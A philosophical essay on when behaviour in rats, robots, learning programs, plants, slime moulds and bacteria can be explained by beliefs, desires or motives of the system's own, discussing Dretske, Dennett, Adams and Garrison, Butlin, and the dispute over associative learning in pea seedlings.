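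Most studies have found sensitivity to the outcome's value after much less training than this, and Iguchi and colleagues accept that their strain of rat may learn slowly. Even so, their experiment shows why researchers shouldn't rely on the devaluation test alone. A rat can be indifferent to the outcome's value because it has stopped thinking about the outcome, or because it hasn't yet learned what the lever does.

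Failures on the contingency test can mislead as well. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that people with the disorder can know that an action no longer affects the outcome and still perform it. People can tell an experimenter what they know, but if a rat were in a similar condition, its pressing would be our only evidence, and we would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned that pressing was useless.

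### How much the criteria can rule out

Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Allen and Bekoff also made the general objection that nobody can test a single belief attribution in isolation. If a rat goes on pressing for pellets that have made it ill, someone who claims that it acts on a belief and a desire can say that it thinks the pellets in this box are safe, or that it isn't sure the pellets made it ill. No result forces them to give up the claim.

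Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and point out that they had recommended their criteria for their practical value, not their logical force. They had used the thirsty rats to show how a negative result could mislead. But they think attributing beliefs and desires too readily is the greater danger. People find such explanations so natural, and keep them through so many failed predictions, that they extend them to sunflowers turning towards the light. Anyone who holds that beliefs are real states, they argue, has to describe conditions in which it would be wrong to attribute them. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the conditions must be the ones they propose. Those who still attribute the belief to the rat could also test their explanations for the negative result, for example by checking whether the rat will eat pellets from the tray in that box.

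Another objection was that a belief or desire might cause behaviour without the animal reasoning from means to ends. Allen and Bekoff mention a predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's "cognitive map" of its surroundings. States like these could be about something and affect what the animal does, even if no particular response passed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson grant that this is possible, but ask how we could tell that such a state is about anything for the animal, and not just for the person studying it, unless the state can control behaviour that is rational given what the state is supposed to be about.

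Hursthouse's woman who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her rival would fail both criteria, although she acts out of hatred. The criteria would therefore be too strict as a definition of behaviour that depends on intentional states. But we know what her hatred is about from everything else she says and does, much of which is rational in the ordinary way. We would have no such background for an animal whose behaviour never met the criteria.

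Allen and Bekoff also objected that the procedures neglect how animals evolved and live. Heyes and Dickinson answer that evolution is the reason for using artificial situations. Natural selection tends to make behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings whether or not the animal has reasons for it. In the wild, approaching food is usually a way to reach it, so a chick that is merely drawn towards food will look as sensible as one that has a belief about how to get it. The two would behave differently only where approaching food no longer leads to reaching it, as when a food bowl retreats from the chick.

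The argument is convincing within its limits, but tests that rely on unusual situations may miss beliefs an animal does have. An animal might form accurate beliefs about the causes and effects that matter in its life, yet be unable to learn that walking away from a bowl brings it closer. A chick's failure in Hershberger's runway shows that its approach to food isn't flexible enough to cope with a reversal, but it is weaker evidence about whether the chick has beliefs about other things, such as where its mother is.

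### A belief, or only a model of action and outcome

Suppose a rat passes every test. It stops pressing the lever when it no longer wants the pellets, and also when pressing no longer affects whether it gets them. These results show that the rat has a record of what pressing leads to and a record of what that outcome is worth, and that the two combine to control what it does, but they leave open whether the first record is a belief.

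De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that associations can play the role that belief-desire psychology gives to beliefs and desires, in people as well as in animals. On one type of theory, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that has achieved it before. On another, considering an action calls to mind its outcome, which the agent then evaluates. Neither type requires the agent to represent, in anything like a sentence, that pressing a lever produces pellets.

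One response is that such a rat has no beliefs, because a tendency for one idea to call up another is neither true nor false. If salt makes me think of pepper and there is no pepper, I haven't made a mistake. But this response would apply equally to people if de Wit and Dickinson are right about them, and most of us would rather say that some beliefs work through associations. The rat's association also differs from the one between salt and pepper because the rat acts on it, and the action can fail. During the test without rewards, a rat that still likes pellets presses a lever that delivers nothing. Its record puts the chance of a pellet at 0.2 when the chance is now 0, which looks very much like a mistake.

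We can be less sure that the record is about causes. In contingency degradation, the rat presses less even though pellets still follow its presses as often as before. This seems to show that the record is about causes, but a theory of associations can also predict it. If pellets arrive whatever the rat does, the rat comes to expect them whenever it is in the box, and pressing adds nothing to the prediction. On this theory, the rat tracks which events improve its predictions, and might have no idea that one thing makes another happen.

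A short computer program could also pass the tests. It would need a table of the chances that each action produces each reward, a table of what the rewards are worth, and an instruction to multiply the chances by the values. In the invented example, it would give 0 for the lever and 2 for the chain. The program has two separate states that interact to select an action, which is most of what Carruthers requires of a mind. It falls far short of Davidson's standard because it has no concept of belief. Fred Adams would say that nothing in the tables has the fine-grained content of a thought. The tests can't settle this disagreement because all three philosophers would predict the same results.

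Experimenters can, however, check whether the rat uses its record for anything besides choosing the action, as Sterelny requires of a decoupled representation. Devaluation and contingency tests don't show whether it does, because they measure only whether the rat keeps pressing.

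## Deciding whether the system has motives of its own

The short program that could pass the devaluation test chooses between rewards, but a programmer set the value of each one, and pellets are neither good nor bad for the program. We could reasonably say that the goal is the programmer's. A rat's liking for pellets seems to belong to the rat, although the rat didn't choose it.

Evolution raises a similar difficulty. Soon after a cuckoo hatches in another bird's nest, it rolls the other eggs over the edge. There is a good reason to do this, since the other chicks would compete with it for food, but the hatchling presumably doesn't know it has rivals. Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why cuckoos evolved to push eggs out, even if no cuckoo has ever thought of it.

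### Adams and Garrison on having reasons

In 2013 Adams and Garrison proposed that only systems that can act for reasons are cognitive. Their proposal, which Elpidorou examines in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, depends on distinguishing evolutionary reasons, which explain why a species behaves as it does, from *system-centred* reasons, which belong to an individual and explain what it does. A system has a reason of its own when it does one thing to achieve another and represents both the goal and the strategy for reaching it. A man who fetches a ladder to get his cat out of a tree meets this condition. The cuckoo meets it only if something inside the bird represents the result of clearing the nest.

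Adams and Garrison's test is whether a full explanation of the behaviour has to mention what the system's states represent. They don't require reasons to be conscious. They also accept that reasons have a chemical make-up, so finding the chemistry behind a piece of behaviour doesn't show that there was no reason for it. They add that evolution can give a creature reasons, as long as some structure inside the creature represents the goal.

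Elpidorou objects that they assume what they need to prove. They argue that certain systems are not cognitive because we can't explain the systems' behaviour by reasons, but this follows only if cognition requires reasons. If they began from the intuition that these systems aren't cognitive, they would have no argument to offer people who don't share it. This is a good objection to their use of the word "cognitive", but it matters less if we read the proposal as an account of motives, which by definition explain why a system acted.

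Elpidorou's other objection concerns a patient known as DF. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged part of her visual system, and she could no longer recognise shapes by sight. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed her a disc with a slot that they set at different angles. She couldn't report the angle, either in words or by turning a second slot to match, yet she could post a card through the slot without difficulty. Elpidorou argues that no belief of hers about the angle explains her success. He still counts her behaviour as cognitive, partly because she could refuse the task, stop partway through, and learn from her mistakes.

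But DF did have a motive. She wanted to do what the experimenters had asked, and Elpidorou accepts that her beliefs and desires explain why she attempted the task. Like the outfielder, she had a reason to act that didn't explain every detail of her movements, and an animal could too.

### Herbert and the termite mound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built several robots to behave intelligently without reasoning, including Herbert, which collected drink cans. He described them as having goals and making predictions. Adams and Garrison reply that Herbert had no desire to retrieve a can and no beliefs about how to do it. It might have detected cans by their shape, size or colour, but it had no concept of a can or of picking one up. If it had collected cans because it wanted to keep the office tidy, it would have had a concept of what it was collecting and a reason for doing so.

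Adams and Garrison reject the idea that Herbert wanted the can if it kept adjusting its movements until it succeeded, which they consider a crude form of behaviourism. The thermostat supports them, since it also corrects its own output without any apparent desire. But persistence is still worth investigating. If Herbert had gone round a table, moved a chair and waited for a door to open, all to reach a can, a simple rule linking what it sensed to how it moved would have become a less plausible explanation. Kirsh (1991) took a middle position in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, holding that creatures can do a startling amount without concepts, but only up to a point.

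Adams and Garrison say explicitly that their argument is about Herbert and that a robot could in principle operate with reasons. They therefore object to what Herbert lacked rather than to its being a machine.

They also discuss a comparison between a termite mound and a brain, in which the termites act as sensory neurons. The comparison has some appeal because termites detect changes around them and their combined responses keep the mound in working order. Adams and Garrison answer that termites in this role are only *transducers*, which convert one kind of signal into another. Suppose a termite starts repairs whenever it detects moving air. If an experimenter's fan sets it off, we can say that it mistook the fan for a hole or that it responded correctly to moving air. This is the disjunction problem again, and Adams and Garrison suspect that the second description fits the termites better.

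If so, the mound resembles the robots that flocked without representing flocking. Each termite responds to local conditions, and nothing in the colony has to represent an intact mound. Some colony might still represent one, but anyone who attributes a motive to the mound would have to identify the structure that represents it as intact.

A car's navigation device raises the opposite problem. It seems to represent both a goal and a strategy, but the goal is the driver's. Adams and Garrison could say that the device's states have meaning only for the people who use it. To defend this, they would need to explain how a state can mean something to the system that contains it.

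### Dretske on what reasons explain

Fred Dretske tried to explain this in *Explaining Behavior: Reasons in a World of Causes* (1988). Lockery and Stich introduce his problem in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) with a man called Fred, who gets up and walks to the kitchen. We would say that Fred wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and biologists may one day explain every movement of his legs. Dretske wanted to know what Fred's reasons would still explain if they did.

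Dretske began by distinguishing behaviour from movement. If somebody lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything. In his account, behaviour is a process in which an internal state *C* causes a movement *M*. The *triggering cause* sets off the process on a particular occasion, and the *structuring cause* explains why *C* leads to *M* rather than to some other movement.

Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat has tripped a thermostat, which has started the motor. That is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps our friend found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did it as a joke. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer mouse, where moving the mouse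 triggers the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske thought that reasons are structuring causes. His model is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. The rat learns in four steps:

1. Before training, some internal state *C* occurs when the light is on, so *C* indicates this condition, *F*. But *C* doesn't yet make the rat press the lever.
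2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing in the dark earns nothing.
3. After enough rewards, *C* begins to cause the pressing movement, *M*.
4. By Dretske's theory of content, *C* now represents that the light is on.

*C* came to cause *M* because *C* indicated *F*. If some other state of the rat had occurred when the light was on, that state would have come to control the pressing instead. So what *C* indicated helps explain why the rat now behaves as it does, even though a biologist could describe how *C* triggers each press without mentioning what it indicates.

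Dretske counts *C* as a simple belief, following Frank Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) also explains Dretske's account of desire. A link forms between *C* and *M* because *M* brings food, and Dretske identifies the rat's basic desire for food with its tendency to form such links when food follows.

The rat differs from the thermostat in how the link between indicator and behaviour came about. The thermostat's strip also controls the boiler because of what it indicates, but only because an engineer knew it indicated temperature and wanted a switch that responded to temperature. An experimenter designed the rat's box, but the link in the rat formed because of the effect food had on the rat.

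Dretske's formula is easier to satisfy than the devaluation test. An overtrained rat's pressing has the history Dretske describes, even if it is now only a habit. The formula therefore identifies what the rat learned to do for food, but not whether the rat still does it for food.

Ludwig makes a related criticism. Someone who believes that you have insulted him might insult you back, hit you, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If his belief got its content by coming to cause one movement, that history can't explain why it now causes a different one. Dretske could say that learning gives the state a more flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. Lockery and Stich also think Dretske's account is a poor model of human thought, though they think it fits what biologists know about conditioning and is useful for studying animals.

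Ludwig also argues that content comes too late to explain why *C* causes *M*. On Dretske's account, *C* represents *F* only once it has come to cause *M*. The earlier fact that *C* indicated *F* explains this instead. A defender can reply that we point to this earlier fact when we mention the content, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't then just mention the fact itself. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics also complained that Dretske explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not how content helps to cause each particular movement.

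Ludwig's point about timing seems right, and it is a serious problem for Dretske's attempt to show that content itself causes behaviour. It matters less for deciding whose motive explains the behaviour, because the earlier fact still concerns what this rat detected and what happened when it pressed the lever. We can therefore explain the pressing without appealing to a designer's wishes.

### Motives that nobody learned

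Dretske held that reasons explain only behaviour that an individual has acquired during its own life. Without this restriction, his account would apply too widely. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions Dretske's example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must vary with the season and cause the change. If evolution could turn such a state into a reason, the plant would seem to change colour because it thought it was summer.

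Dennett objected that there is no good reason to treat learning and evolution differently, because both work by trial and error and keep what succeeds. If a few weeks of rewards can give a state in one rat the function of indicating light, thousands of generations of selection should be able to do the same for a state that every rat is born with. Dretske kept the distinction and accepted that it rules out innate beliefs and concepts.

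He could point out that learning changes the animal whose behaviour we want to explain, whereas selection changes which animals exist. The gilia's ancestors left more descendants because they changed colour, but nothing that has happened to this plant has connected its state to the colour of its flowers. This is a good reason to say that the plant hasn't learned anything, but it is less clear why a motive has to be learned. Ludwig imagines a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. As with Swampman, we would still be inclined to explain this person's actions by his reasons.

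Many human motives also seem to depend on innate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes *instrumental* desires, for things we want as a means to something else, from *intrinsic* desires, for things we want at least partly for their own sake. Some intrinsic desires are not innate, such as a fan's desire for a particular ice hockey team to win. Others, such as the desires for pleasure and adequate food, may well be innate. If innate desires couldn't be a person's own, Fred's desire to go to the kitchen would be his, but the thirst that caused it would not.

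Dretske's account of desire seems to avoid this result. A rat doesn't have to learn to find food rewarding in general, even if incentive learning teaches it how rewarding a particular food is. Its desire for food can be innate and still be its own, because that desire helps to explain what the rat itself learns to do. Dretske is therefore close to Adams and Garrison, who also allow that evolution can supply motives. He would still disagree with them about a creature that represented a goal from birth but never learned anything.

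### Learning the right answer and learning to get results

Butlin thinks Dretske's account is too broad, even with the learning requirement. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned each category a probability for a given picture, then adjusted its internal connections after a comparison with the correct label. Patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to produce the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's formula, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

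Butlin proposes that an agent must also behave *instrumentally*, which means producing outputs because they contribute to success over a series of interactions. AlexNet can't do this, since its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, a system receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. DQN, a program from 2015, learned to play Atari video games this way, with the game's score as its reward.

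The system keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and arriving in situation *s′*, it corrects its estimate in proportion to

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *a′* is the best action available in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

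Suppose the system is playing a game in which it can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door that earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. The first time the system takes the treasure, the error is 10, so its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. Opening the door has never earned a point, but the system now gives it a higher estimate than taking the coin, so it has learned to open the door because of what that leads to.

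This comes close to doing one thing in order to achieve another, which is what Adams and Garrison require. But people decided that the treasure was worth 10. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. But he told Dennett in a letter that an artefact might acquire meaning of its own by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. The view in the letter is more defensible, because an engineer who builds a system that learns hasn't done its learning for it, though she may have chosen what it learns to pursue.

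### What it takes to want something

Whether a chosen reward can become the system's own desire depends partly on what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The simplest form of this theory implies that a person with a stutter wants to stutter, and that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Michael Smith and others therefore add belief, so that someone who wants a mango is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one.

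This version also has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player might believe that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief might cause him to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can explain why this isn't a desire. They hold that a desire has the function of bringing about what it is for, and the player's belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults. But this variant again makes having a desire depend on where a function comes from.

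Another theory says that wanting something to be the case is tending to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends this by imagining creatures that can't act but are pleased by some things and distressed by others. He thinks they would have desires. The usual objection is that pleasure is an effect of getting what we want, and an effect can't be its own cause. The theory also seems to require consciousness. However, *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure represents how good something is for an organism and can be unconscious, as when signals from the gut register sugar and fat.

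Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's suggestion into a third theory, that an organism wants something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He bases this on evidence about the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which seems to be a common cause of the actions, feelings and some of the thoughts that go with desire. Schroeder thinks pleasure is one of the system's effects, whereas Carolyn Morillo had identified pleasure with the system's activity. Rats without working reward systems apparently still enjoy tastes, which supports Schroeder's view. Oddly, his theory implies that a creature that couldn't move or feel could want sunny days, provided that it represented them and learned in the right way.

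The table applies the theories to an animal's hunger, a thermostat's set point, and the rule that awards points to a learning program.

| Theory of desire | Hunger | Set point | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act on beliefs (Smith) | Involves a desire for food if the animal is disposed to do what it believes will bring food | Not a desire, because the thermostat has no beliefs for it to work with | Not itself a desire, though training may produce a system disposed to pursue some outcome |
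| Tendency to pleasure (Strawson) | Involves a desire for food if eating pleases the animal and going without distresses it | Not a desire, unless thermostats have feelings | Not a desire, unless the rewards please the system |
| Driver of reward-based learning (Schroeder) | Involves a desire for food if representations of food drive the animal's learning | Not a desire, because the thermostat doesn't learn | The source of a desire if the system represents what earns the points and learns by means of that representation |

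All three theories allow for hunger without desire. A newly hatched animal might open its mouth when its stomach is empty, with no belief about food, no feeling and no learning. All three also distinguish a desire from a reward function, which is a rule for awarding points. The trained system might represent the treasure, the score, or neither. Finding out what the system pursues therefore requires examining what it learned, as well as what its designers rewarded.

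### Whether human purposes are borrowed too

Dennett thinks the distinction between a system's own purposes and borrowed ones is much shallower than it looks. He describes a drinks machine that an American company built to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state we can call *Q*. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into *Q*, we say the machine has made a mistake.

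Now suppose a company in Panama installs the machine to accept quarter-balboas. American mints once struck these coins from the same stock as quarters, and standard machines couldn't tell the two apart. *Q* is now the correct response to a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What *Q* means, and whether the machine has made a mistake, depend on what people are using the machine for.

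Jerry Fodor, Searle and Dretske could all accept this, because they think the machine's purposes, unlike human ones, are derived from its users'. Dennett challenges them with a story about someone who arranges to hibernate until 2401. To protect the sleeper, engineers build a robot that can find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because somebody built it to preserve the sleeper, then ours should be too, since, as the biologist Richard Dawkins argued, natural selection built us as machines that preserve our genes.

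One objection is that we can't have borrowed our purposes from genes or natural selection, because they don't want anything, whereas the robot's engineers knew what it was for. Dennett accepts that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as when it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the rhythm of their beating. In his view, this is enough to give an organism's parts a purpose, and there is no further fact about what they are really for.

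Other critics appeal to what people know about themselves. Saul Kripke sympathetically presents the view that each of us knows directly what we mean by "plus", but that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on its designer's intentions. Dennett answers that if natural selection made us, nothing guarantees that we are right about what our own thoughts mean. People do misjudge their motives, as Davidson's poisoner might have done, but it is much harder to believe that there is no fact about what somebody wants when she asks for a glass of water.

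Some philosophers of biology look for the difference in self-maintenance. An organism has to keep feeding and repairing itself to go on existing, so it has a stake in what it does, whereas collecting cans did nothing to keep Herbert running. This distinguishes Herbert from an animal, but Dennett's robot also has to find energy and stay out of danger. Having a stake in an outcome is also different from having a motive, since the cuckoo benefits greatly from an empty nest whether or not it represents that outcome.

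Dennett's comparison is strongest against the idea that a purpose can't be a system's own if it came from somewhere else. Human desires came from somewhere else too, and as he points out, our interests can diverge from those of our genes. A couple who use contraception act on desires that evolution gave them, in a way that defeats what those desires evolved to achieve. The desires belong to the couple because they explain what the couple do, including things we wouldn't expect from the desires' evolutionary function.

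By the same standard, Dennett's robot might come to have motives of its own. He imagines another robot persuading it to abandon its mission and work for something else. Failing the sleeper wouldn't show much, since a faulty navigation device can misdirect a driver without wanting to. But suppose the robot left the capsule, planned for years around its new project, and changed its methods when they stopped serving that project. The sleeper's wishes would not explain this, and an explanation would probably have to mention the goal that the robot now represented. Searle would still call its intentionality as-if. The drinks machine has no such goal. The size and weight of the coins explain when it goes into *Q*, and the company's plans explain why it is in Panama.

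## Judging plants, slime moulds and bacteria

Nobody built the pea plant to do a job, so any goals it has can't belong to a manufacturer, as a drinks machine's do. Pea plants, slime moulds, yeasts and bacteria have no neurons, but most of the standards philosophers have proposed for belief and desire don't mention neurons, so we can give these organisms the same four tests as a rat. Much of the published debate is about whether they have "cognition", which makes it hard to see which test a given experiment bears on.

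### A garage door with more sensors

Adams's comparison of a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door with a sensor seems fair. In each case a single trigger produces a single response, so by Bennett's unity condition we don't need a belief or desire to explain it.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants often respond to several conditions at once, and cite evidence that plants can combine information about more than 20 conditions. In a 2008 experiment by Li and Zhang, thale cress seedlings grew in a bottle with ordinary nutrient gel above salty gel. The roots first grew straight down, but they began to curve upwards before they touched the salty layer. Li and Zhang concluded that the roots had sensed the rising salt and decided to avoid it.

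A garage door with a second sensor would also respond to two conditions. The root might follow a rule that weighs gravity against salt, and curve upwards when salt has the larger effect. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo accept that plants may combine cues in simple ways, such as letting a high level of salt override gravity, and that the analogy with animals would then be unjustified. They conclude only that Adams can't dismiss the richer explanation. That is fair, but Bennett favours the mechanistic explanation when the two are tied.

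In 2010 Cahill and colleagues tested a more complicated combination in velvetleaf, a common weed. They grew it alone or with a competitor, in soil where the nutrients were either evenly spread or patchy. *Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) reports that plants growing alone spread their roots widely in both kinds of soil. With a competitor in even soil, they kept their roots away from the competitor's, but they did so less in patchy soil. The soil made a difference only when there was a competitor, so we can't predict the result by adding fixed effects for soil and competition. However, a rule that adds points and applies a threshold would produce most of the result. A competitor and even soil would each count for one point, and the plant would hold its roots back when the total reached two.

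The creeping plant *Potentilla reptans* comes closer to meeting Bennett's condition. Gruntman and colleagues (2017) simulated three kinds of neighbour competing with it for light. The plant grew more steeply upwards among dense neighbours of its own height, grew larger leaves, which help in shade, among tall, dense ones, and sent out longer runners among tall but sparse ones. These responses have little in common as movements, but each is a good way of getting light in its setting. Explaining them by a goal therefore unites them, as it unites an animal's many ways of getting food. But there are only three responses, so Bennett would probably call this explanation permissible but not very good.

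Bacteria are a clearer case. *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, thin hair-like structures. Rotating them one way drives the cell forward, and rotating them the other way makes it tumble and face a new direction. The cell repeatedly measures the chemicals around it and tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive one is rising. Lee and colleagues call this decision making, and by their definition it is, because the bacterium selects between alternatives using information that it evaluates by what keeps it alive. But a single rule explains all of this behaviour, so these decisions are no better evidence of belief than the flick of a chameleon's tongue.

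### Pea roots and uncertain supplies

The behaviour of pea roots looks more like a considered choice. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) cut off the tip of each plant's main root so that side roots grew into two separate pots. Both pots received the same average amount of nutrients, but the level was constant in one and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was enough for their needs, and more in the variable pot when it was too low.

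This would be a sensible way to handle risk. Suppose a plant needs 4 units of nutrient. If the average is 2, a constant pot never supplies enough, while a pot that alternates between 0 and 4 does so half the time. If the average is 6, a constant pot always supplies enough, while a pot that alternates between 2 and 10 fails half the time. Dener and colleagues concluded that the plants respond strategically, and the results fit a theory of risk that biologists also apply to animals.

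However, each root might only be responding to the nutrients around it. Suppose a root grows by 0, 1, 6, 9 or 10 millimetres when the local nutrient level is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 10 respectively. Growth is slow in poor soil, rises steeply as nutrients increase, and then levels off because the root can't grow much faster.

| Average level | Growth in the constant pot | Average growth in the variable pot |
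|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (0 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| 6 | 9 | (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 |

The invented roots switch pots as the peas did, though nothing in the plant compares the pots or registers a risk. In poor soil, the good spells add more growth than the bad spells take away, and in rich soil they add less. Real peas may not work like this. Lee and colleagues note that when roots grow more in one place, they often grow less in another, which suggests that the whole plant coordinates them. But roots that draw on a shared supply of sugar would show the same pattern, because sugar used by one root is no longer available to the others.

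### Preparing for sunrise, cold and hunger

The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, follow the sun during the day. Overnight they turn to face the place where it will rise, and they keep doing so for several days without any sun to follow. This illustrates Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's objection that Adams confuses anticipation with one explanation of it. A representation of the sunrise would explain why the leaves turn in advance, but so might an internal clock combined with some lasting trace of the direction of earlier light.

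Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are right that finding a clock would not rule out that the leaves anticipate sunrise. But to know whether the leaves *represent* the sunrise, we have to ask about the mechanism, as Adams does.

*Lavatera* also casts doubt on one of Adams's claims. Colaço reports that Adams thinks a person can wrongly believe she is in the sun, whereas a plant's working sensors can't be mistaken about sunlight. But *Lavatera* turns its leaves at night, when there is no sunlight to sense. If somebody turned the pot round after dark, the leaves would probably face the wrong way at dawn, even though every part of the plant was working. On Millikan's theory, this would be a mistake, because turning at night helped the plant's ancestors only when their leaves ended up facing the sun. The example would not satisfy Sterelny, because as far as anyone has shown, the plant uses information about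 the sun's direction only to turn its leaves.

A slime mould can also be ready for something that doesn't happen. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues studied *Physarum polycephalum*, which spends part of its life as a single large cell that creeps in search of food. They exposed it to three short spells of cooler, drier air at equal intervals, and it slowed down during each one. They then kept the air warm and damp, but the slime mould tended to slow down again when the next spell was due.

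Saigusa's group explained this with a model in which the cell contains many oscillators with different periods. Regular cold spells bring the oscillators with a matching period into step, and these stay in step for a while afterwards. A child's swing also keeps returning on schedule after someone pushes it three times and walks away, but it doesn't represent the next push. The slime mould might be different if slowing down in advance helped its ancestors survive regular cold spells, because Millikan could then say that its state represents the next one. If its timing is only a by-product of rhythms that serve some other purpose, she would have no reason to say this.

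The yeast that prepares to use galactose does so because low or falling glucose is a reliable sign that the glucose will run out. Wang and colleagues (2015) point out that this is bound to happen when cells use up a mixture of nutrients at unequal rates, and suggest that such preparation may be common. Sims describes a case that would count as a mistake, in which glucose dips slightly in surroundings where it is generally plentiful and the yeast spends energy on enzymes it doesn't need. But we could also say that the yeast responded correctly to falling glucose. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, which is the same difficulty as with the bacteria whose magnets lead them into oxygen.

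Novoplansky (2016) reported a similar case in young peas, whose roots grew more in soil where nutrients were increasing than in soil that was richer but not improving. He took this to show that the plants anticipate future conditions. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that the roots may only be combining chemical signals over time, as bacteria do.

In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* (2025), Vishton and Bartosh kept sensitive plants on a three-day cycle, with the lights on for half of each of the first two days and off for the whole of the third. The plants gradually began to move more in the dark hours before the lights were due than at the same time on the dark day. They then changed the length of the days, and argue that the plants were tracking the number of light periods rather than the time. Even if this is correct, the plants may not need a concept of number.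 A Venus flytrap closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, because the first touch leaves an electrical charge and the second takes it over a threshold. A sensitive plant could similarly have a state that advances one step with each light period and resets after the dark day.

### Whether peas learn that a breeze means light

Devaluation tests need an organism that can learn that one event leads to another. Adams thinks that plants don't learn in the sense that animals do, and that what plant scientists call learning is genetic change over generations. An experiment on sensitive plants seems to contradict him, because the plants changed within their own lifetimes. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted plants 15 centimetres. The plants folded their leaves at first but stopped before the end of the first 60 drops, and the effect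 lasted for up to 28 days. But this was habituation, in which an organism stops responding to something harmless, and it doesn't involve learning that one event leads to another.

In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) claimed to have found associative learning in peas. Each seedling grew in the dark in a Y-shaped tube with a small fan and a blue light attached to its arms. Three times a day for three days, the fan ran alone for an hour, then with the light for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some seedlings the fan and light were on the same arm, and for others they were on opposite arms. The experimenters kept changing which arm had the light, so the fan's position best predicted where the light would appear.

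On the fourth day, 26 seedlings were given the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that, if the earlier pairing still held, the light would appear in the arm opposite the one last lit. Another 19 seedlings had neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm last lit. Of the 13 test seedlings for which the fan and light had been on the same side, 8 (62%) grew towards the fan, while 9 of the 13 (69%) for which they had been on opposite sides grew away from it.

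Of the 26 seedlings, 17 grew where the fan predicted light, while none of the control seedlings grew into the corresponding arm. But the fan might only have disrupted the seedlings' usual growth towards the last light, so that each went left or right at random. If so, 17 or more of the 26 would go the predicted way about 8% of the time. We therefore can't confidently rule out disruption from the first experiment, although in a second experiment most of the seedlings trained in the daytime also grew towards the fan.

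Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the procedure with more plants and an observer who didn't know how each had been trained. The fan had no significant effect in either the same-arm condition (61 test plants and 60 controls) or the opposite-arm condition (42 and 40). However, Markel's controls tended only slightly to grow towards the last light, whereas all of Gagliano's had done so. Markel also had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they had grown too fast or too slowly.

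Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the experiment was unsuitable because light didn't reliably attract Markel's peas. Pavlov's dogs already salivated at food, but peas that weren't reliably drawn to light could hardly have learned to treat the fan as a sign of it. Gagliano and colleagues suspected that the mazes had been too close together, so that light leaked from one to another.

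Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that the lamp inside each maze supplied most of the light a seedling received. Markel found it surprising that all of Gagliano's controls had grown towards a light that had been on for only an hour, after earlier periods of light from the other side. Most experiments on growth towards light shine it from one direction for at least three hours, and thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after one. Markel accepted that peas might still be capable of associative learning.

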